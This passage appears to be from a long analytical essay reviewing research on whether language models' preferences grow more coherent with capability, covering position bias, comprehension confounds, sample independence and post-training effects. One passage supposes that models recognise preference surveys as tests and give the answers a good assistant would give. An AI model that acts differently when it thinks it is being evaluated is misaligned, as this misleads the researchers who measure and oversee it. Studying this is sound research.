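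Models do differ widely on two of Buchanan and Foster's measures. The first is the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Adding a third portfolio that is worse than both of the original two should not change a model's odds of choosing one of those two over the other. If the odds change by a factor of f, the score is 2/(1 + f), so it is 1 when nothing changes and 0.67 when the odds double or halve. Average scores run from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. For a single comparison, a score of 0.122 would mean that the irrelevant option had changed the odds about fifteenfold. The second measure is reflexivity, which tests whether a model is equally likely to choose either of two identical portfolios labelled A and B. Scores run from 0.000 to 0.836, and Llama 3.1 8B again has the highest.

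Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest models, may look the most coherent because its choices are partly random. A model that chose by coin flip would get a perfect score on both measures, because its odds would be even whatever the options. Buchanan and Foster estimate that a given difference in value between portfolios shifts Llama's preferences about a fortieth as much as it shifts Gemma 4's. The three models that respond least to differences in value also have three of the four highest scores for ignoring irrelevant alternatives.

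There is still room to improve on these measures, but a model can score well on them just by having weak preferences. A fairer version would compare the effect of an irrelevant option with the effect of a relevant change, such as an extra percentage point of return. A model would score well only if it reacted to the return and ignored the irrelevant option.

### The distance to the frontier

The strongest models that Wang and colleagues tested are GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and developers have since released much stronger ones. GPT-4o had the highest MMLU score in the 2025 paper. Epoch AI, the research institute that compiles the ECI, gives its first version a score of 128 in *GPT-4o (May 2024)*. It gives Gemini 3 Pro, the predecessor of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a score of 154. In September 2026 it put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167, which is 39 points above GPT-4o and perhaps a dozen above the best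 models that Wang and colleagues tested. OpenAI has already replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*.

Someone comparing Intelligence Index scores could miss this gap. GPT 5.4 scores 57 in Wang and colleagues' paper, and GPT-6 Astra also scores 57 on Artificial Analysis' page. But Artificial Analysis revised the index in between, so the two scores are on different scales.

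Studies of this kind will probably always trail the frontier, because by the time researchers have tested a leading model and written up the results, another has usually overtaken it. Epoch AI estimates that the pace of progress on the ECI nearly doubled in April 2024. It also reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023, while the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted little more than three months.

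Developers could close the gap, since they have the new models first. Wang and colleagues point out that Anthropic already reports revealed preferences for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos in its system cards, the documents that accompany a model's release. Those reports cover how helpful, harmless, difficult and urgent a task is, and how much agency it involves. But they deal with a single model family, and knowing which tasks a model favours isn't enough to work out how often its choices form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

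Cost is not much of an obstacle for outsiders either. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* leaves out the latest frontier models because of the expense, but it needed thousands of essays, translations and reports, with three judges for every comparison. Wang and colleagues spent about $800 in total on model calls for 20 models, covering their three choice experiments and the free-form sessions. New flagship models cost more per answer, but anyone with a modest budget could put the same 900 pairs of questions to each one as it comes out.

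## Separating preferences from understanding of the question

Testing every new flagship model would show whether coherence keeps rising, but not how much of the rise comes from changes in the models' preferences. Suppose a weak model has to choose between a kayak (option A) and a rise in interest rates (option B). It may misread one of the descriptions, favour the kayak but reply with the wrong letter, or reply "A" regardless of the options. Any of these mistakes can make consistent preferences look inconsistent.

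### How much mistakes alone could explain

A model with a fixed ranking that gets each comparison wrong with probability e has a cycle probability of e(1 − e). If the error rate fell from 20 percent to 1 percent over a series of models with the same values, cycles would fall from 16 percent to about 1 percent, a steep drop like the one in the 2025 charts. So we can't tell from a falling curve alone whether the models' values changed. This doesn't prove that the published curve came from mistakes. Every cycle probability between 0 and 25 percent matches some error rate, so the formula would fit any curve in that range.

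The formula makes three assumptions that don't hold for real models: the model has a complete ranking without ties, it is equally likely to make an error on every pair, and its errors are independent.

Slips are probably more common on close pairs, where they create fewer cycles. One wrong comparison creates as many cycles as there are outcomes ranked between the two. In a list of 500, confusing two neighbours creates none, while confusing the best with the worst creates 498. GPT-4o seems to fit this pattern, since its utility model mispredicts 8 percent of held-out pairs. If those were slips spread evenly over all pairs, about 7 percent of triples would be cycles, but the reported figure is about 2.5 percent.

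A model can misread an outcome and still look perfectly coherent if it misreads it the same way every time. One of the 500 outcomes is becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. A model that always took this to mean becoming a famous chef would rank it too high, but the mistake would not create a cycle in its preferences.

Repeating the question also removes some mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues pool twenty answers per pair, so a model that errs at random on 30 percent of its answers would get the majority wrong on only about 3 percent of pairs. If a weak model still has many cycles after this averaging, random mistakes are not enough to explain them. The model either repeats the same mistake on a pair, has no clear preference in many pairs, or bases its answers on something other than the content.

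### Answers decided by position

Position bias is the easiest of these problems to measure. Wang and colleagues shuffled which option came first and counted cycles in the raw choices. Here, a model that always picks the first option has a cycle probability of 25 percent, because the random order determines every choice. If a model picks the first option regardless of its ranking on 40 percent of pairs and follows a fixed ranking on the rest, it goes against that ranking on 20 percent of all pairs and has a cycle probability of 16 percent.

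Some of the measured biases are very large. When two work tasks were otherwise equally attractive, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first by odds of 257 to 1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the second by about 40 to 1.

When Wang and colleagues left out the strongly biased models, the correlation between capability and cycles weakened to −0.60 on questions and −0.25 on work tasks. They excluded any model whose bias gave one position at least a 76 percent chance of winning between equally attractive options, which removed six of the 20 models on questions and seven on work tasks. (On questions, the correlation between the two rank orders, which is less sensitive to extreme models, was −0.43 and could be chance.)

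The result for work tasks is hard to interpret. With 13 independent models, a 95 percent confidence interval around −0.25 runs from about −0.70 to 0.35, which is consistent with either a strong trend or none. Five of the seven excluded models come from the weak end of the sample, so excluding them narrows the range of capability, which tends to weaken a correlation. Still, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that weak models with strong position biases may have inflated the original trend.

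They nevertheless consider the unfiltered results more representative, because they regard circular preferences as incoherent whether the cause is position bias or a truly inconsistent utility function. This is a fair way to describe a model's behaviour, since anyone who controls the order of the options could exploit either fault. It is less helpful for forecasting. If stronger models merely stop favouring the first option, they have become better at answering questionnaires, which is little evidence of whether they will pursue goals.

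Position bias can't fully explain the rise in coherence, though, because preference strength also rises with capability, and Wang and colleagues calculate that strength with the bias removed. This correction doesn't rule out random misreading, which would still weaken a model's measured preferences.

### Indifference or a locked answer

Mazeika and colleagues support their reading of position bias as indifference with an example. They asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, and it answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and it chose the car when they lowered the sum to $1,000.

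They also found that utility models predicted held-out choices much better with averaging over both orders of the options. This supports the indifference reading less strongly than they suggest, because averaging cancels a habit of picking A whatever its cause. The fit should improve even if the model picks A because it is confused.

The car example is better evidence, because the habit shows up only near the price where the two options are about equally good. In Buchanan and Foster's investment choices, position bias is likewise concentrated where two portfolios are close in value. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that models judging other models' answers show the strongest position bias when the answers are close in quality.

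But options that are close in value are also hard to compare. Researchers have found that option order strongly affects models' answers on multiple-choice tests, where one answer is correct and indifference makes no sense. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) cites earlier work that traces this effect to uncertainty between the top choices. A model that can't tell which option is better may therefore behave just like one that rates them equally.

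A model can also habitually favor an option's letter rather than its position. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites evidence that the letter usually matters more, and that a preference for "A" persisted across 43 models after researchers randomized the order of the options. Mazeika and colleagues' averaging cancels both habits, because the outcome that comes first is also the one labelled A. But the averaged results don't show which habit affected the answers, or how often.

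Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, call such a habit a position lock. They compare it to a student who always marks the first option without reading. The student seems to have balanced views if the examiner reverses the order of the options on half the exam papers.

Won and colleagues gave nine models 18 dilemmas, mostly in Korean, and collected 40 answers to each, half with the options in each order. Their index of commitment is 1 if a model never changes sides on any dilemma and 0 if it splits evenly on all of them. A dilemma counts as locked if the model's most common answer letter stays the same when the options swap places. The share of locked dilemmas correlates with the index at −0.986. The researchers point out that this follows almost automatically from the definitions, since a fully locked dilemma adds nothing to the index.

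Changing the set-up was more informative. Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 0.34 through Anthropic's subscription command-line tool and was locked on 11 of the 18 dilemmas. An indifferent model would be counted as locked on about six by chance. Through Anthropic's API, with reasoning still off, Opus scored 0.66 on the same dilemmas and was locked on seven. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 0.06 in a restricted set-up and was locked on all 18 dilemmas, but it scored 0.63 when it could reason before answering.

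A change of software removed the locks, which should not have happened if they expressed a stable indifference. Won and colleagues claim only that the low scores can't be read as neutrality, not that the higher scores are the models' true values. The problem also affects at least one strong model, Opus 4.8, so an unsuitable set-up could make a strong model look less coherent than it is and make a real trend look flatter.

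Averaging can also distort which options a model seems to like. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses experiments in which models chose between human-written and model-written texts. Llama 3.1 70B appeared to favour its own product descriptions 19.5 percentage points less than those of other models. But the order of the texts decided 72 percent of its choices involving its own descriptions, compared with 26 percent for the others, and this pulled the score for its own descriptions towards 50 percent. The gap disappeared among choices that stayed the same when the order was reversed.

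It would help if researchers published the share of locked pairs next to every coherence score. They could also extend the car experiment to weak models. If a model answers "A" because it is indifferent, it should be locked only around one price and stop being locked once the price is clearly too high or too low. A confused model should stay locked, or switch unpredictably, over a much wider range of prices.

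### Letting models decline

Researchers can test for indifference more directly by offering it as an answer. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in pairs. The models could choose one of the two values or reply "Equal Preference" or "Depends". They gave one of these neutral replies in 48.2 to 100 percent of comparisons, depending on the model.

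This suggests that a forced choice often produces a ranking from a model that would not otherwise have given one. How often this happens may differ for Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes. A model can sensibly answer "depends" when asked whether truthfulness matters more than privacy, but that answer would be much odder if the question were whether the harm of an asteroid strike outweighs the benefit of a kayak. A model may also have learned in training to avoid taking sides on moral questions. Neither reason for answering "depends" implies that the model has no preference about concrete events.

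Researchers who add a neutral option still have to rotate the order of the options, because the order can affect whether a model chooses the neutral one. In multiple-choice tests, the Korean model switched between answering and abstaining on 7.8 percent of questions when only the order of the options changed, although its overall abstention rate barely moved.

To interpret the trend, researchers could compare how often models give neutral replies with how consistently they choose when forced, as models improve. If stronger models give fewer neutral replies on the same list of outcomes, they may be forming preferences that weaker models lack. If they give just as many but choose more consistently when forced, they may only be getting better at producing answers that fit their earlier ones.

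### City populations as a baseline

Chawla and colleagues come closest to measuring how much inconsistency is unrelated to preferences. They gave seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters four lists of 50 items. On the two factual lists, the models judged which of two American cities has more people or which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. On the other two, they judged which of two jokes is funnier or which of two pedestrians a runaway car should hit. The factual questions don't require a preference, so any inconsistency in the answers to them must come from gaps in knowledge, misreading or the format.

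Their test uses strong stochastic transitivity, the rule that the rate of choosing x over z should be at least as high as the rates for x over y and y over z. They measure how far the x–z rate falls short, average the shortfall over many triples, and compare it with what sampling noise alone would produce. To estimate the noise, they score each item by its average win rate, fit a curve that converts the gap between two scores into a choice rate, and simulate 1,000 sets of answers. The curve can have any shape as long as a larger gap never lowers the rate, so the test doesn't depend on Thurstone's formula.

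The shortfall was larger than noise could explain for every model on every reported list, even within a single wording and order. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but would strongly prefer to sacrifice the old woman before the athlete.

The next table shows the median excess shortfall, in percentage points, across the eight combinations of wording and order. Higher numbers mean less coherence. The bottom row shows the rank correlation between model size and inconsistency, where −1 would mean that every larger model is more consistent.

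| Model | City populations | Half-lives | Jokes | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 6.3 | 7.7 | 5.8 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.4 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.0 | 5.5 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.1 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.0 | – | 1.7 | 8.6 |
| Rank correlation with size | −0.94 | −0.70 | −0.83 | −0.59 |

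Chawla and colleagues did not formally test the effect of size, and seven models are too few for a firm conclusion. But as the confound predicts, larger models are more consistent about city populations, where no values are involved, and consistency is more closely linked to size there than on moral dilemmas. Plotted alone, the first column would look much like the 2025 charts and could be mistaken for evidence of emerging values.

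We can also use the factual score as a correction. If we subtract each model's inconsistency on cities from its inconsistency on moral dilemmas, the remainder has almost no relationship with model size (a rank correlation of 0.07). This correction is rough because mistakes about cities and mistakes about dilemmas may not simply add up. The larger models are also newer, so we can't separate the effect of size from that of release date.

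Qwen 3.6 35B shows that one kind of inconsistency can occur without the other. Its choices about cities are almost perfectly consistent, so it has no trouble with the labels or the format, but its moral choices are about as inconsistent as those of Gemma 3 12B. The inconsistency in its moral choices probably doesn't come from a failure to follow the question.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that such a model has several rankings and uses different ones for different answers. Its answers could then form a cycle even though each ranking is consistent, just as a parliament can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A although each member is consistent. They find the same structure in factual mistakes, where they call it structured confusion. For example, Denver is the 19th-largest American city, but two of the rankings they infer for DeepSeek-R1 14B place it third, and the most heavily weighted one places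 it 41st. Errors on comparisons with Denver are therefore linked, whereas e(1 − e) is based on the assumption that errors are independent.

They also report how often triples of cities violate strong stochastic transitivity at all: 42 percent for DeepSeek-R1 14B, 40 percent for Qwen 2.5 14B and 12 percent for Gemma 4 31B. Elsewhere they put DeepSeek's average at 5.7 percent, so they seem to have counted violations in two different ways. The comparison between the three models is more useful than any of the absolute rates. (Most of these violations aren't cycles, since a rate can fall short while the order of the cities stays intact.)

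City populations are an imperfect baseline because comparing them requires remembering facts as well as understanding the question. A model could understand "You receive a kayak" without knowing how many people live in Louisville. A better control would use comparisons that require only reading, such as which of two gifts costs more when both prices are in the text. If the models from the 2025 charts answered these questions as well as comparing the 500 outcomes, we could see whether coherence about outcomes rises faster than coherence about prices.

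### One model, many politicians

A model that understands every question might still be showing a skill instead of a preference. Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer questions about 150 policies in the roles of more than 30 political figures and party averages, using prompts that began with a line such as "You are Joe Biden". They then fitted a utility model to the answers in the usual way.

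The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those of the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. Random errors pull correlations towards zero, so the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez utilities must also have been consistent, with almost no independent noise. If half the variation in each set had been independent noise, their correlation could not have exceeded 0.5.

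The same network can thus produce two nearly unrelated rankings, each apparently stable, and one sentence can switch it between them. This suggests that coherence partly reflects the ability to answer consistently from one point of view. Developers train chat models to play a helpful assistant, and stronger models may give more coherent answers because they are better at staying in that role.

A model that can answer consistently in an assigned role may also have preferences of its own, just as an actor can answer as Trump for an hour and still have her own political opinions. But we can't tell from a high coherence score whether a model is expressing its own preferences or playing a role. Researchers could compare how coherence grows with capability when models answer as themselves and when they answer in assigned roles. If it grows at the same rate in both cases, improving skill at keeping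 to a ranking would explain the trend without any deepening of the model's own preferences.

Some of the worry remains under this explanation, because a system that can consistently hold any ranking can consistently hold a harmful one, whether the ranking comes from a user's prompt or from a fault in training. In that case, rising coherence reflects a growing capability, and a forecaster who expects stronger systems to be more capable may have already counted it.

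### Understanding as part of having a preference

Defenders of the trend can object to calling comprehension a "confound", because an agent has to understand two outcomes before it can prefer one of them. A toddler has no view on interest rates, and if she forms one later, nobody would dismiss it as an artefact of her better reading. Similarly, a weak model that can't tell what the descriptions mean may have no hidden ranking for its mistakes to obscure. Its preferences may form as its comprehension improves.

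This reply is mostly right about current models. A model that understands the outcomes and ranks them consistently has consistent preferences, however it acquired them. The e(1 − e) calculation assumes that the weak models had the same ranking all along, which nobody has shown.

The reply doesn't justify the extrapolation, because growth that came from better comprehension ends when comprehension is complete. Suppose misreading causes errors on 16 percent of comparisons in one generation of models and halves with each new generation, while near-ties and other lasting causes add a steady 2 percent. Over six generations, the total error rate is 18, 10, 6, 4, 3 and 2.5 percent. The formula then gives cycle probabilities of 14.8, 9.0, 5.6, 3.8, 2.9 and 2.4 percent, with a lower limit of about 2 percent. Over the first three generations, the cycle probability falls each time to a little over 60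 percent of its previous value. Someone who saw only those three would predict 1.3 percent for the sixth, about half the true figure.

The limit may be close for the simplest outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, because there isn't much more to understand about them. It could be much further off for a national carbon tax or a legal change that lets AIs own property, because a stronger system might foresee consequences that current models miss. Coherence about these complicated outcomes, which matter more for what a powerful system might do, could keep growing for some time after coherence about the simple ones has levelled off.

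A forecaster should therefore extrapolate only the part of the trend that remains after controlling for comprehension. The city comparisons allow one rough correction, which leaves coherence on moral dilemmas growing very little with model size. The correction rests on seven small models, too few to conclude that the true growth is zero, but anyone who wants to extend the whole 2025 curve to systems that already understand the questions now has to justify doing so.

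## How many independent observations there are

Seven models are too few to settle how coherence grows with size. The longest model list behind the 2025 charts has 33 entries, but those models come from seven developers, with 14 from Alibaba's Qwen team and 9 from Meta, and they all came out within about two years. If something in Alibaba's training makes its models unusually coherent, it raises all 14 of their points on the chart, and treating those points as independent counts the same cause 14 times.

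### Shared parents and shared data

Models from one developer may share a parent model as well as data and methods. Developers often distil small models from large ones, training the small model on the large one's answers. Models from different companies can also share a parent. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1 14B, one of the seven models in the city-population test, by training a Qwen 2.5 14B model on answers from its much larger R1. Qwen 2.5 14B is also in that test, so two of the seven have the same parent.

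Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* that preferences can spread through distillation. They trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B on survey answers that leaned towards one group, such as Democrats, until the copies leaned the same way. They then distilled these copies into three smaller models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. The smaller models acquired these leanings even though the distillation data contained no explicit opinion questions.

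Shared data can have a similar effect. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. On questions about immigration, the probability that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model took a neutral stance rose by 38 percentage points. With Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, the same model's neutrality rose by only 1 point and its support for immigration rose by 15. They suspect that models trained on WildChat pick up GPT-3.5's tendency to give neutral answers. If so, a model from Meta and one from Alibaba can resemble each other because both were trained on an OpenAI model's answers.

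Both studies measure which views a model expresses, not how coherent its choices are, and two models could share opinions but differ in coherence. Still, the studies make it hard to treat even models from different developers as fully independent. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become more alike as the models get stronger, and they think overlapping pre-training data is the likely reason.

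### Counting with a design effect

Pollsters face the same problem when they interview several people in one household, because relatives tend to agree. The usual correction is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of models, m is the number of models per developer, and ρ is the similarity between models from the same developer. If ρ is 0, a developer's models are no more alike than any others. If ρ is 1, they are interchangeable. Statisticians call the divisor the design effect.

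With 33 models from seven developers, m is 4.7. If ρ is 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 3.7 × 0.8, or about 4, so the 33 models count as about 8 independent observations. The 20 models that Wang and colleagues tested come from ten providers, so m is 2, the design effect is 1.8, and the models count as about 11. The smaller sample provides more information because a model from a new developer adds more than another Qwen model does.

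The value of 0.8 is an assumption, not an estimate, and the answer depends on it:

| Assumed ρ | 33 models, 7 developers | 20 models, 10 providers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 19 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 13 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11 |
| 1 | 7 | 10 |

Some evidence suggests that 0.8 is too high. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* compares two OLMo-3 models with 32 billion parameters, Instruct and Think, which start from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a model partway through training) and differ only in their later training. Its measure, μ-decisiveness, is like Wang and colleagues' preference strength but runs from 0 to 100, so a predicted 80-20 split counts as 60. Instruct scores 61.3 and Think scores 33.2. Part of this gap may come from the test, since the researchers suspect that the Think model's chat format distorts another of their measures. But another pair of models with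 a shared parent model also differs a lot. DeepSeek-R1 14B is twice as inconsistent as Qwen 2.5 14B on moral dilemmas.

The formula is also designed for averages. For a correlation, clustering reduces the effective number of observations only to the extent that a developer's models resemble each other in both capability and coherence, so the relevant ρ is roughly the product of the two similarities. The Qwen models differ widely in capability, ranging from 0.5 to 110 billion parameters. If the similarity were only 0.3 in capability and 0.8 in coherence, the product would be 0.24 and the 33 models would count as about 17. But the formula also assumes that every developer contributes the same number of models. With the actual, uneven numbers and a ρ of 0.8, the count falls to about 4. Eight is only a reasonable middle guess.

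### What a smaller count does to the correlations

Fisher's transformation is the standard way to put an interval around a correlation r. It converts r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). Wang and colleagues' correlation between capability and cycle probability, −0.67, becomes a z of −0.81. If their 20 models are independent, the standard error is 0.24, and the 95 percent interval for z is −0.81 ± 1.96 × 0.24. Converted back into correlations, this gives the earlier interval of −0.32 to −0.86.

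If each of the ten providers counts only once, the standard error grows to 0.38 and the interval runs from −0.07 to −0.91. Capability could then account for between less than 1 percent and 83 percent of the variation in cycles.

The 2025 correlations are mostly stronger, so they can remain distinguishable from zero even with fewer independent observations. With eight, the interval is 0.43 to 0.98 for decisiveness and −0.96 to −0.19 for cycle probability. The weakest 2025 result, the error in valuing means by their ends, has an interval of −0.91 to 0.24 and could be due to chance. The main trends probably run in the reported direction, but the intervals are too wide to give reliable slopes.

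The dots on the chart are also dependent because they all come from the same questionnaire, and adding more models would not change that. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) divides the variance in preference scores among the model, the instrument (the way of asking), the outcome and their combinations. It attributes 87.6 percent of the variance that separates one model from another to the three-way combination of model, instrument and outcome, so how two models compare depends heavily on what researchers ask and how they ask it. Wang and colleagues' replication used new questions and made the models carry out their choices, so it probably adds more evidence than testing another dozen models on the original 500 outcomes would.

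### What else changes from one generation to the next

Even 33 independent models couldn't show that scale causes coherence, because newer models differ from older ones in many ways besides scale. In Wang and colleagues' sample, cycle probability correlates about as strongly with release date as with the Intelligence Index. Anything developers have steadily changed over the same period would produce a similar curve.

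One candidate is post-training, all the training that follows the initial stage of learning to predict text. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* reports a μ-decisiveness of 65.3 for Alibaba's finished Qwen3-14B. The researchers also trained the base version, which has had no post-training, on more web text and then post-trained it on 200,000 examples. Their version scored 18. Both models have 14 billion parameters, so parameter count can't explain the gap. Benchmark ability might explain it, since the researchers' version averaged 38 on a mix of science, knowledge, instruction-following and tool-use tests, compared with 81 for Alibaba's.

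Ability explains much less in another of their experiments. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic documents to give it an unusual habit, such as promoting itself. Across four such habits, its average score on the ability tests fell only from 79 to 73, but its μ-decisiveness fell from 84.8 to 41.6, well below that of the untouched Qwen model with a fifth as many parameters. A developer can therefore change coherence a great deal while changing capability very little, although this experiment lowered coherence and so doesn't prove that better post-training raised it in the first place.

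Some post-training methods may raise coherence scores directly. Liu and colleagues compared several, including direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to give a chosen answer a higher probability than a rejected one. DPO made models confident in their answers regardless of the mix of opinions in the data. On a forced-choice questionnaire, that confidence would count as decisiveness. The team also found that how far a model exaggerated the majority opinion in its data depended more on the sequence of training methods than on the choice of base model.

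Newer models are also more likely to reason before they answer. Of the eleven strongest models in Wang and colleagues' sample, eight always reason or can choose to, compared with three of the nine weakest. Models that reason also tend to have less position bias. On work tasks, when the options are equally attractive, the average bias of models that don't reason gives odds of about 11 to 1 in favour of one position, compared with about 1.8 to 1 for the other models. Position bias creates cycles, so some of the apparent effect of capability on cycles may be due to reasoning. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tries to separate the two effects by testing nine model variants with reasoning off and seven with it on.

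Two other changes are harder to measure. Developers now train models to have a particular character, in some cases with documents based on a written "constitution" of values. A model trained this way can obviously draw on that character to answer questions about values consistently. Recent models also show more evaluation awareness, meaning that they can often recognize a test. A model that recognizes a preference survey might give the answers it thinks a good assistant should give, which could make them more consistent than its ordinary behaviour. Wang and colleagues worry less about this in their own experiments, because their models had to do the work they chose and there was seldom an obviously right choice. Their experiments are also harder to recognize as tests than a survey that lists items such as kayaks and asteroids.

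### Size within a generation, and change between generations

Suppose a developer releases three generations of models, each in a small, a medium and a large size. All three sizes score 80 on coherence in the first generation, 88 in the second and 94 in the third, because post-training keeps improving. Newer models also do better on benchmarks, so a chart of all nine will show coherence rising with capability, even though a model's size has no effect on its coherence. The chart would also rise if only size mattered and the small, medium and large models scored 80, 88 and 94 in every generation.

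In *your model organisms might be fried* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Tan and colleagues report that within a model family, more capable models have more coherent preferences. Across families, coherence also rises with capability, but not consistently among the most capable models. The scores in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* are similarly uneven. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model with 284 billion parameters, has a μ-decisiveness of 67.7, barely above Qwen3-14B and far below Llama 3.3 70B, from 2024.

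Forecasting future systems requires the trend between generations, because developers will change more than model size when they build the systems of 2028. But that trend combines many changes, and it will continue only if developers keep making changes with the same effect. The trend across model sizes helps show how likely that is. If size alone raises coherence, more computing power will keep raising it whether or not anyone wants it to. If post-training is responsible, developers have some control over how coherent their future systems will be, and a forecaster has to predict their choices.

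The 2025 list includes both Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5 at 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Comparing sizes within each generation would roughly show the effect of size, and comparing the two generations at each size would roughly show the combined effect of other changes. All eight models come from one developer, so the results might not hold for other developers' models.

### A better design

The clean experiment is to train several sizes of model on the same data, give them all the same post-training, and save checkpoints along the way. If coherence still rises with size, differences in reasoning habits or character training can't be the reason, because every model had the same post-training.

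Checkpoints show when a trait appears during training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) follows sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, through 85 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B. It compares which questions each checkpoint is sycophantic about with which ones the finished base model is sycophantic about. The correlation stays at or below 0.15 through the second stage of pre-training and rises mainly in the third, where it reaches 0.65. If coherence also appeared late, and at the same point in models of every size, the kind of data used in that stage would explain it better than size does.

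Bhatia and colleagues did something similar for expressed values, using two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen 3. They found that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, mostly sets a model's values, and that later training on standard preference data seldom changes them much. Researchers could check whether coherence jumps during supervised fine-tuning. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* measures coherence at several post-training checkpoints of OLMo-3, but only for the 32-billion-parameter size, so it can't separate the effect of scale from that of post-training.

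Eighty-five checkpoints are not 85 independent observations, since they all come from one training run and neighbouring ones are often nearly the same. They can show in detail how coherence developed in one model, but finding out whether it develops the same way in others requires separate runs, preferably by different developers.

Most outsiders can't afford to train a series of models, but they can add family-level effects to the regression, as linguists do with languages. French and Italian share features because both descend from Latin, so they are not two independent pieces of evidence about how grammar works. *Computational Typology* (2025) tests whether a language's type of affix (such as a prefix or suffix) is related to its type of adposition (a word such as "under" that comes before or after its noun). After adding an effect for each language family, the paper finds a clear correlation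 across families but can't determine whether there is one within them.

For language models, the regression could be

coherence = a + b₁ × (average capability of the model's generation) + b₂ × (the model's distance from that average) + developer effect + noise.

Here b₁ estimates the trend between generations, and b₂ estimates the trend within a generation, where models differ mainly in size. The developer effect accounts for anything that makes all of one company's models more or less coherent than other companies' models. With only seven or ten developers, the estimates would be rough, but their uncertainty would at least be visible.

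An even simpler check is to leave out one model family at a time. Wang and colleagues report this check for tedium aversion, where the correlation with capability is weakest, at 0.49 (p = 0.05), without the Gemini models. They don't report it for coherence, but anyone can run it on their published data. On the 2025 charts, Qwen is the first family to leave out. If the slope shrank sharply without it, the trend would mostly reflect how one company's models improved between its first and last generations of 2024.

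## Stricter tests in which coherence does not rise with scale

Leaving out one model family shows whether the published slope depends on one developer, but it still relies on the published measures of coherence. Coherence does not reliably rise with scale in two 2026 studies that use other measures.

### Improving one option step by step

Suppose a model chooses a backup generator over a year of free bus travel. If the offer is now a better generator, the model should still choose it over the bus travel. If the model switches to the bus travel, yet ranks the better generator above the ordinary one, its preferences contradict each other in a cycle: better generator over ordinary generator, ordinary generator over bus travel, and bus travel over better generator.

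In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar built a test around this idea, which they take from the philosopher Caspar Hare. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step ladder. The steps differ in quality rather than quantity, so a ladder might lead to an excellent generator but not to five generators. Many of the original outcomes didn't qualify, either because people disagree about what makes one better than another, as with careers, or because they don't come in degrees, as with an AI having a legal right.

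The researchers then audited 146 ladders with another model, GPT-5.5. They kept a ladder only if GPT-5.5 agreed with its order in at least 95 percent of direct comparisons between steps and could put the seven shuffled steps back in exactly the right order. A third check was for steps that changed more than the intended property. One hundred ladders passed all three checks.

To test a model, they had it choose between each step of a ladder and each of 30 fixed statements about other things, ten times in each order. Each pairing of a ladder with a statement gives a curve of seven choice rates, so the 100 ladders produce 3,000 curves per model. Strict monotonicity is the share of these curves in which making the option better never lowers the rate at which the model chooses it. A curve with rates of 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1 passes, while one with rates of 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 1 fails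 because the rate drops at the fifth step.

Strict monotonicity averages 59.5 percent over 16 configurations, each a model with reasoning either on or off, and ranges from 10.1 to 80.1 percent. The researchers think a model with coherent values would score close to 100. The next table covers the six models they tested both ways. The last two columns give the share of curves with a detectable trend, meaning a statistically significant change in the choice rate along the ladder.

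| Model | Monotonic, reasoning off | Monotonic, reasoning on | Trend, reasoning off | Trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 standard | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

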